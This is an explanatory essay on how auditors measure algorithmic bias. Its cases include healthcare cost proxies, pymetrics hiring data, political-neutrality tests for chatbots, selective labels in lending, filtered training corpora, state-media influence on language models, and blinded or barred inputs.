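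Both sides also counted arrests, although a court wants to know about crimes. ProPublica quotes an earlier study of a rival product on whether bias in the justice system might "distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the 51% is too high, and neither side's calculation would reveal it.

### When the target stands in for something else

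The health-care algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu use as their main example is probably the best-documented case of a model that predicts a stand-in for what its users care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to pick patients with complex needs for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

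The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who accepted cost as the target would have found little evidence of bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers list several possible causes of the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of doctors and doctors' own attitudes, but they could not separate these with their data.

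The researchers estimated the effect on patients in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but not what the hospital would achieve by changing the target. To estimate that, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in a model that predicted cost, and 26.7% in one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The better target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well short of 46.5%.

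Changing the target from cost to health made the model modestly worse at identifying the patients who spend the most. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those whom the health model ranked highest. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might reasonably prefer the cost model. The original developer's choice to predict cost was also normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

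Counting chronic conditions also involves an assumption. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly dealt with this by checking blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements. At the same score, Black patients were sicker on these measurements too.

Leaving the final decision to doctors changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the programme at random among people with similar scores.

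A paired test would have missed this problem, because two invented patients identical except for race would have received identical scores. The researchers found the cause because they could see the inputs, the target and what later happened to the patients, which is unusual access for outsiders.

### Which decisions to count together

After choosing a measure and a target, an auditor still has to choose which decisions to include in the same calculation. Bommasani and colleagues studied this choice using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees played, then recommended applicants who played similarly. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could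 not edit or veto the findings.

The company's own researchers had already pooled its recommendations and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, well above the rule's threshold of 0.80.

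But US guidelines apply the rule job by job, and an applicant competes for a particular job. When the researchers calculated a ratio for each position, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-favoured group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

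Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' plain-language summary, describes hypothetical software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If an auditor averages the two, the differences cancel out. Averaging could also hide a difference between loan types at the invented lender. Suppose half of each group applies for car loans and half for mortgages, and the lender approves 76% of group A for each type. It might approve 80% of group B for car loans but only 44% for mortgages. The totals would still be 760 and 620 and the overall impact ratio 0.82, but the ratio for mortgages alone would be 0.58.

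When the data are divided more finely, a few of the many small comparisons will look bad by luck. To limit this, the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and they applied a standard statistical correction for running many tests. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. They give both figures and suggest the uncorrected one may matter just as much to a regulator choosing whom to investigate. Even grouping jobs by broad occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Following New York City's guidance on bias audits would probably hide it too, because the guidance's worked example appears to merge data from several employers.

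About 60% of applicants in the study did not give their race. The data come from one company with an unusual method, so the findings may have little bearing on software that reads résumés. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. The summary states that the system "discriminated against" applicants, but the paper itself treats adverse impact as grounds for an investigation, after which an employer can still defend a test that serves a real business need. The standard may also not last. A 2025 executive order put the legal theory of disparate impact under scrutiny, and its effect on employment law was still unclear when the paper appeared.

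Comparing groups also misses harm to individuals. Of the people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what it would be if the decisions were independent. One explanation for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant who fit one model poorly tended to fit others poorly too.

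The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants against 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. A company could still pass the four-fifths rule for every job while repeatedly rejecting the same people, as long as those people came from all groups in similar proportions. Whether that counts as bias again depends on the standard chosen.

### Political neutrality

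Lenders and hospitals eventually learn, at least partly, whether their predictions were right. But nothing that happens later will show whether a chatbot's answer about abortion or taxes was neutral, so an auditor of political bias depends even more on the standard she starts with.

The US government has adopted a standard for bias in the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order. The principle of "truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The principle of "ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral,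 nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Department of Energy (2026) describes these as principles that agencies "must enforce", but the memo sets no test or pass mark. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

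A buyer who relies on these documents is relying mostly on what the seller says about itself. The neutrality principle is also hard to audit from outside because it concerns the developer's intention. An auditor might show that a model gives warmer answers to one party's supporters, but she could not tell from the answers whether the developer intended this or whether it came from the training data. Agencies are not required to request the system prompts and training records that might settle the question.

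In August 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also criticised draft contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, including the "unbiased AI principles" in them (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested, and its terms took effect on October 19 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That same week, the Pentagon issued its own buying guidance in support of the two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

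Without an official test, developers have written their own. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A grading model checks the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or escalating the user's charged language. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, published a month later, uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, for example an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. Anthropic counts refusals separately because a model that refused every request would treat both sides equally but help neither.

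These tests use different ideas of neutrality. A chatbot that volunteered opinions on every subject, half left-wing and half right-wing, might look balanced overall but would be marked down on OpenAI's test each time. One that kept its opinions to itself but wrote more persuasive essays for one side would do worse on Anthropic's.

Paired requests work best when the disagreement is about values, such as whether the state should tax inheritance, and badly when the evidence favours one side. If someone asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they do not, a truthful model should treat the requests differently, but a test of symmetry would penalise it for doing so. The two federal principles conflict in the same way. A tester who leaves such questions out must decide which political disputes the evidence has settled, which is often what the parties disagree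 about. Many questions also involve both evidence and values. For example, how many jobs a higher minimum wage would cost is partly an empirical matter, but deciding how many would be too many requires a value judgement.

Someone also has to choose whose politics to balance. In a pair built around the positions of the two main US parties, the neutral point is the midpoint between them, but a voter in Sweden or India might place it elsewhere. Both companies chose the topics, wording and grading model for their own tests. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so an outside auditor can at least rerun the test with a different grader, or replace the pairs she thinks are unfair and see how much the scores change.

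## Whether an audit can find bias caused by missing training data

Some bias comes from missing records. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot train its next model on their outcomes. A language model is not trained on text that a government censored or a developer removed. In both cases someone's earlier decision created the gap, so the data contain little information about the people most affected by that decision.

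### Repayments that nobody recorded

The invented lender's true positive rate, the share of good borrowers it approves, is 90% in both groups. A real auditor could not calculate that figure, because she would not know how many of the people the lender refused would have repaid. In group A, the lender approved 760 people, of whom 720 repaid, and refused 240. If none of the 240 would have repaid, the lender approved every good borrower, and the rate is 100%. If all 240 would have repaid, it approved 720 out of 960 good borrowers, or 75%. By the same reasoning, the rate for group B could be anywhere from 59% (540 out of 920) to 100%.

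The gap between the groups, A minus B, could therefore be anything from −25 to +41 percentage points. The true gap is zero, but an auditor who assumes nothing about the refused applicants has to report that the lender might be treating either group much worse than the other, or both the same. Data on ten times as many applicants would not narrow this range if the lender approved and refused them in the same proportions.

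Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only people accepted in an earlier decision have a recorded outcome, or "label". The auditor can still calculate the selection rates and the share of approved applicants who repay, since neither depends on what refused applicants would have done. The lender's groups differ on both measures. The two error rates are equal across the groups, but the auditor cannot calculate them without knowing what refused applicants would have done.

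*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that if an auditor calculates true positive rates from approved applicants alone, the gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in the calculation has already been approved, so the rate is 100% for both groups, even if the lender refused all but one of one group's good borrowers.

### How a group can stay shut out

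Lenders retrain their models on repayment records, but they only get these records for applicants the current model approved. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes how this can exclude a group permanently. Suppose the first training data contain no examples of people in the group repaying a loan. The model predicts that everyone in the group will default, so the lender refuses them all. The lender then gets no new repayment records from the group, and the next model makes the same prediction.

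A group can end up in this position in several ways. Past discrimination may have kept its good borrowers out of the records, as when US lenders refused loans in and near Black neighbourhoods. Its members' records may contain more errors. Or the lender may tighten its approval rule once, in a bad year. In one simulation by Chien and colleagues, a single such change shut the group out in every later round.

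In their main experiments, the researchers simulated 12 rounds of lending, with 100 new applicants in each round and some refused applicants trying again. The group at risk made up 15% of the population, and they deleted its good borrowers from the initial training data. They also ran the simulation without the deletion. The table shows the results for one of their eight invented populations. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen good borrower a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

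| | Good borrowers deleted | Nothing deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group approved | 0% | 58.6% |
| AUC on the lender's own records | 0.795 | 0.779 |
| AUC on the whole population | 0.671 | 0.777 |

The lender that excluded the group looked slightly more accurate on its own records than the lender that did not. An auditor with access to all its files would have found the same misleading figure of 0.795.

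She could still have noticed that the lender approved nobody from the group. That would not prove a mistake, because everyone in the group might have defaulted, and the only way to find out would be to lend to some of them. She would also have to know which group to check. Chien and colleagues give the example of applicants under 35 who have no credit card, whom an auditor comparing races or sexes would probably not examine as a group. Their simulations use simple, invented populations, so they show that a group can keep being rejected in this way but not how often it happens.

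### What an auditor can recover

To narrow the range, an auditor needs either an assumption about the refused applicants or results from loans made to some of them. The table shows the results of several methods for the invented lender, whose true gap is zero.

| Method | Assumption | Gap, A minus B (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds | None | −25 to +41 |
| Imputation | Refused applicants repay as often as approved ones in their group | +14 |
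| Imputation | 23% of refused applicants in each group would repay | +7 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Refused applicants repay at most half as often as approved ones in their group | −14 to +23 |
| Loans to a random 10% of refused applicants | Those chosen take the loan and repay as any borrower like them would | Typically about −8 to +8 |

Imputation means filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. It is common in consumer credit, where lenders call it "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) states that its version requires approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details to be equally likely to repay. This condition fails if, for example, a loan officer refused some people because of a remark that she never wrote down. And if the lender has a strict cut-off score and has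 never approved anyone below it, the predictions for those people are extrapolated from people with higher scores.

The cruder imputation in the table produces a 14-point gap because it assumes, in effect, that the lender cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones. The true positive rate then equals the selection rate, which is 76% for group A and 62% for group B. The other imputation uses a repayment rate of 23%, which is the correct average for all 620 refused applicants. But 33% of those refused from group A would have repaid, compared with 16% of those from group B. The 23% rate is therefore too low for group A and too high for group B, which creates a false gap of 7 points.

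Valdrighi and colleagues find that the size of such distortions in each group depends on the average prediction error among refused applicants, multiplied by the share of the group that the lender refuses. They warn that a lender training its model to reduce the measured gap may end up exploiting these errors, shrinking the measured gap without shrinking the real one.

A lender can replace the assumption with evidence by lending to some refused applicants at random. The invented lender would make 24 such loans in group A and 38 in group B, and on average 8 borrowers in A and 6 in B would repay. Multiplying by ten gives the correct totals, 80 and 60. The remaining uncertainty of about 8 points either way comes from the small samples, and more of these loans would reduce it.

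This is expensive, since about 48 of the 62 loans would go bad, and the defaults would damage the borrowers' credit records. Chien and colleagues add that random approval treats identical applicants differently, which may be illegal in some settings, and that it gathers data on small groups slowly. If a group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender approves 1% of them at random, it gets a repayment record from that group for only one in every 10,000 refused applicants. In the simulation above, approving 1% of refused applicants at random raised the excluded group's approval rate from 0% to 14.6%, still far below 58.6%.

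They also tested "recourse", in which the lender tells refused applicants what to change to be approved. This raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%, but the simulation assumed that every refused applicant made the changes and that the changes made them better borrowers. In reality, some might only make their applications look better. Also, if an applicant pays off a debt, gets a loan and repays it, an auditor does not learn from this whether the original refusal was a mistake.

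When nobody will make such loans, the auditor can use sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under different assumptions to see how much it changes. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Fragility of Fairness* for 14 datasets often used to test fairness methods. They judged that 85% of the datasets were missing people or outcomes in a selective way. For one dataset, allowing up to 5% of the recorded outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing was enough for the largest possible gap in error rates to reach the measure's maximum. Comparisons of selection rates were less sensitive to these problems.

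Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions gives "a false sense of security", and they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible. For the invented lender, assuming that refused applicants repay at most half as often as approved ones cuts the range from 66 points to 37. That reduction depends on the figure of half, which an auditor cannot verify from the lender's records. The auditor can at least publish the range with and without the assumption, so that readers who doubt it can use the wider range.

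### Text that a filter removed

Developers of language models usually start with a huge copy of the web and discard what they consider junk. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a collection made this way. To remove offensive language, C4's makers had dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist. The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep rude words out of suggested searches.

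Dodge and colleagues could see what was missing from C4 because they could compare it with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 topics and found that only 31% of the pages fell under largely sexual topics. Other topics included medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of excluded pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

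They also estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the blocklist |
| --- | --- |
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A model built from tweets may be inaccurate on longer documents, and a page's dialect does not show who wrote it. Still, only a very large error could explain a sevenfold difference.

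This is strong evidence about the data but little evidence about the models trained on them. Dodge and colleagues expected those models to work worse on text by and about minorities, but they did not test this by training one model with the blocklist and another without it. They did look for a link between C4 and a known bias. A question-answering model trained on C4 tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones, and positive words were more common near "Jewish" than near "Arab" in C4 itself (73.2% against 65.7% of the words that carried a sentiment). The patterns match, but the researchers acknowledge they did not show that one caused the other.

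The audit was possible because the researchers had the discarded pages. Someone with only the finished collection could have found that 0.07% of its documents were in African American English, but could not have told whether the web contained so little or the filter had removed it. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers document what they leave out as well as what they keep, and advise against using blocklists.

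### Censored encyclopedias

Governments also influence what is available to copy. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, and most people there use Baidu Baike, a similar site whose staff review every edit before it appears. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries, which made it attractive to developers, but it had none on the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) tested whether this difference carried over into software trained on each encyclopedia.

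The study used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Other researchers had already made one set from Baidu Baike and one from Wikipedia by the same method. Compared with the Wikipedia set, the Baidu Baike set had "democracy" and related words closer to words such as "chaos", and words about the Communist Party closer to positive words.

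Yang and Roberts then built programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. The best program was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the programs made different mistakes. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, they tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about figures whom the Party admires more positively. One headline was about the Taiwanese president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Human readers labelled it positive, as did one program with Wikipedia's embeddings, but the same program labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's.

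Yang and Roberts expected dissidents' names to be more closely associated with negative words in Baidu Baike, but they found this with only one of their two word lists. They think the site contains too little about dissidents for the names to be strongly associated with any words. If so, an audit that measures slant can miss censorship that removes a subject.

Nobody knows what Baidu Baike would look like without censorship, so the researchers used Wikipedia as the nearest comparison they could find. They could not separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two sites, such as who chooses to write for them.

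### From state media to chatbots

In a larger study, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to trace the influence of state media through to commercial chatbots. They combined six studies because no single test could cover every step.

The researchers began by looking for state-written text in training data. The Chinese government gives newspapers articles to print, and an app called Xuexi Qiangguo distributes other articles the government has approved. The researchers collected about 730,000 of these articles and looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That was 12 times the number they found in a similar test with Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that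 mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the data.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers in the second study tested the models for traces of the state's articles. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of those articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages, which suggests that their training data included the state's text.

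The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained three copies of Llama 2 13b, a fairly small Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. One copy was trained on Chinese articles scripted by the government, another on unscripted Chinese news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and the third on general Chinese web pages with the matching documents removed. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and another AI model judged whether the copy's answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

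Training on 6,400 scripted articles made the answers more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers also asked copies trained on 64,000 documents whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on general web pages still answered that it was, while the copy trained on scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

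In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. An AI judge found the same pattern for four commercial models, with figures from 68.8% to 88.2%. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results.

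The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the descriptions differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more favourable in English.

All these models are now old, but Waight and colleagues have rerun three of the studies on newer ones and put the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page, the link with press freedom also persists.

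The reruns used somewhat different methods from the originals. The researchers now leave out questions that a model refused to answer, including a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the comparison of countries. In the test of memorised phrases, newer models completed more of the state's phrases than older ones. But the *Memorization Evidence* page explains that the newer models were also told to continue the text without comment, which may account for some of the increase.

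### Why the answers alone could not show the cause

An auditor who had only the chatbots' answers could see that they were more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese, but several things could explain the difference. People writing in Chinese may be warmer about China for reasons unrelated to state media. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. A developer might also have trained the model differently in each language after its initial training, or made it refuse certain political requests. And countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages.

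Waight and colleagues could weigh these explanations only because, besides examining models' answers, they could search an open dataset and retrain a model whose weights were public. But they could not do the decisive experiment, which would be to train a commercial model twice, with and without the state's text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, points out that the training of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is largely hidden from outsiders. The Llama experiment is an imperfect substitute because the model was small and was trained on the state's articles last, and later text probably influences a model more than earlier text.

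The researchers write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", and argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. The evidence supports that conclusion fairly well, but it does not show how much of any commercial model's slant comes from state media. It is also stronger on the effects of text that governments add than on the effects of text they remove. The Llama experiment only added articles, and nobody can retrain a model on the criticism that Chinese writers would have published without censorship.

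A future audit of answers could also miss the problem. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the difference between languages by, for example, translating every question internally. The state's text would still be in the training data, but an auditor who compared answers in the two languages would no longer find a gap.

### Whether filtering can correct a slant

If state media distort a model, removing them from its training data might make it less biased, and at least one developer has tried this. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained a model called TildeOpen for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that the company first removed websites on blacklists of Russian propaganda outlets, many of them banned in the EU. It still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in what remained, as might be expected if Russian state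 text spreads to other sites the way Chinese state text does. So it sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The argument for doing this is reasonable, since a developer has to choose some training data, and keeping everything a government has published favours whoever publishes most. But deleting whole topics presumably removed Russian critics of the war along with its supporters, and gay Russians' own writing along with attacks on them. C4's blocklist also removed harmless pages about gay people.

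Bergmanis and colleagues do not report whether the filter worked. The five benchmarks they list for the basic model cover grammar, reading comprehension, school exams and general knowledge, and none measures political slant. An auditor could test the filter the way Waight and colleagues tested scripted news. She would train one copy of a small model further on the filtered Russian text and another on the unfiltered text, then ask both the same questions about the war in Ukraine. If their answers differed, the filter had an effect. To call that effect a correction, she would also need a standard for an unslanted answer.

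## Whether restrictions on an algorithm remove bias or hide it

Filtering training data is one way to restrict an algorithm. Lawmakers and developers also forbid models from using certain facts about a person or giving certain answers. Some of these rules prevent bias and others create it. An auditor may struggle to tell which, because a restriction can remove the evidence of bias without removing the bias.

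### Barred inputs

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from setting terms by race, sex, age or marital status, even where the information would improve their predictions, and many states put similar limits on insurers. Such a ban is easier to enforce on software than on people. A loan officer can't forget the race of an applicant he has met, and nobody can easily prove whether it influenced him. A developer can delete the race column from the data before training, and an auditor can check the list of inputs. The ban also guarantees that two applicants who differ only in race get the same score.

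*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) argues that deleting a column leaves its information in the rest of the data. Gillis used the remaining variables in Boston-area mortgage applications to predict two barred characteristics, age and marital status. Her model separated applicants above the local median age from those below it with an AUC of 0.84, and predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.9, where 0.5 would be guessing. These were mostly traditional lending data, and a lender with shopping or phone records could probably do better. A lender's model can use information about age without estimating anyone's age, by giving weight to things that older borrowers have in common.

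A restriction can also bar proxies, the variables that stand in for a trait such as race. Postcodes are the usual example, but they carry legitimate information too, since local house prices affect whether borrowers default. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell any borrowers apart. Gillis had to simulate the default rates, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real lenders. But the result shows that several weak proxies can together substitute for a strong one.

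Some legal scholars still want to regulate inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each input, based on US employment law, and argues that judging a model only by its accuracy conflicts with that law. This is a fair objection, because a proxy for race can be a very accurate predictor. But testing one input at a time may miss a proxy formed by several inputs together.

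### What a blinded model gets wrong

Blinding can also make a model less fair. Suppose a college has 200 places and 600 applicants, 300 from each of two groups. In each group, 100 applicants would earn an average grade of 80 in their first year, 100 would earn 70 and 100 would earn 60. Group B's scores on the entrance test match their later grades. Group A's applicants had coaching, which added 10 points to their scores without improving their grades. The college trains a model on past students to predict grades from scores, and leaves group membership out of its inputs.

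| Test score | Later grade, group A | Later grade, group B | Blinded model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 80 | no applicants | 80 |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| 60 | no applicants | 60 | 60 |

The model ranks all applicants who scored 80 equally, although those from group B will earn grades 10 points higher than those from group A. The college admits the 100 applicants who scored 90, all from group A, and fills its other 100 places at random from the 200 who scored 80. On average, it admits 150 people from group A and 50 from group B, and their mean grade is 77.5. A model that used group membership would select the 200 applicants who will earn a grade of 80, half from each group.

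Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make this argument more generally in *Algorithmic Fairness*, and use college admissions data to show that including race as a predictor can increase both equity and efficiency. They argue that a college should always use the most accurate prediction and express any preference for fairness in how it acts on that prediction, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. In a later paper, Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude from a theoretical model that regulators should require firms to disclose their algorithms but not otherwise restrict training.

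The college could instead bar the test score because it is a proxy for group A. It would then have to choose at random. It would admit about 100 people from each group, but their mean grade would fall to 70.

The example favours the critics of blinding, because coaching helped everyone in group A equally. Suppose only half of them had coaching, which added 20 points to their scores. A model given group membership would predict a grade of 70 for anyone in group A who scored 80, including people who had no coaching and will earn 80. Their predictions would be lower because of their group, which is the unfairness the ban is meant to prevent. A college that recorded who had coaching could avoid both mistakes without using group membership. Usually, though, nobody has recorded what distorted a score, and often nobody knows.

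Gillis also warns that adding race as an input does not always reduce a disparity. In one of her simulations, a model given borrowers' race used it to predict that white borrowers were less likely to default. She thinks the effect is hard to predict, and that US law might not allow a lender to use race even to reduce a disparity.

Blinding may also have a drawback for individuals. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) found that removing race from a ranking algorithm made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. The outcomes were already fairly arbitrary. When the researchers retrained the algorithm on resampled versions of the same data, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%.

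### Testing for harm when nobody recorded the group

An auditor who cannot see the groups would find nothing wrong with the college's blinded model. Applicants with a prediction of 75 average 75, and a paired test would show that equal scores get equal treatment. An auditor who can split the results by group would see that, among students with that prediction, group B averages 80 and group A averages 70, and that the college admits 50% of group A and 17% of group B. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that discarding demographic information also makes bias harder to detect in real systems. A regulator can address this by keeping group membership out of the model but requiring the company to store it for the auditor.

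Often no one has recorded applicants' race. US mortgage lenders must ask for it, but most other lenders are generally not allowed to, and many of the job applicants in the pymetrics records had not given theirs. When race is missing, an auditor can estimate it from names and addresses. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group, and adjusts it for the make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood.

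Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of people with an applicant's surname and 80% of people in her neighbourhood belong to group B. Group B gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and group A gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability that she belongs to group B is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. If the groups differed in size, the auditor would first divide each weight by that group's share of the population. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

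Errors in these estimates can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender assigns each applicant to the more likely group and gets 20% of each group wrong. If the lender approves the misplaced people as often as the rest of their true group, the errors mix the groups and the measured gap shrinks. But the people from group B whom she mistakes for group A probably live in group A's neighbourhoods, and they may be richer than the rest of group B. The last row of the table assumes that the lender approves 80% of them, and 60% of the people from group A whom she mistakes for group B.

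| Groups used in the audit | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True groups | 76% | 62% | 0.82 |
| Estimated, errors unrelated to approval | 73% | 65% | 0.89 |
| Estimated, errors related to approval | 80% | 58% | 0.73 |

With the same number of errors, the lender passes the four-fifths rule comfortably in one case and fails it in the other. An auditor could tell which case applies by asking a sample of applicants which group they belong to.

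### Barred answers

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes three stages at which developers can restrict what a chatbot says. They can filter the data used in the model's initial training, called pretraining, so that it never learns about a subject. After pretraining, they can train the model further to decline some questions or prefer some answers. Or they can add controls at the time of use, such as hidden standing instructions (a "system prompt") or a separate program that blocks certain questions and answers. Filtering changes the model most deeply but requires retraining it from scratch. Controls at the time of use are cheap and quick to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

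China's rules apply to all three stages. According to Ball and Hackemann, the country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". It also requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

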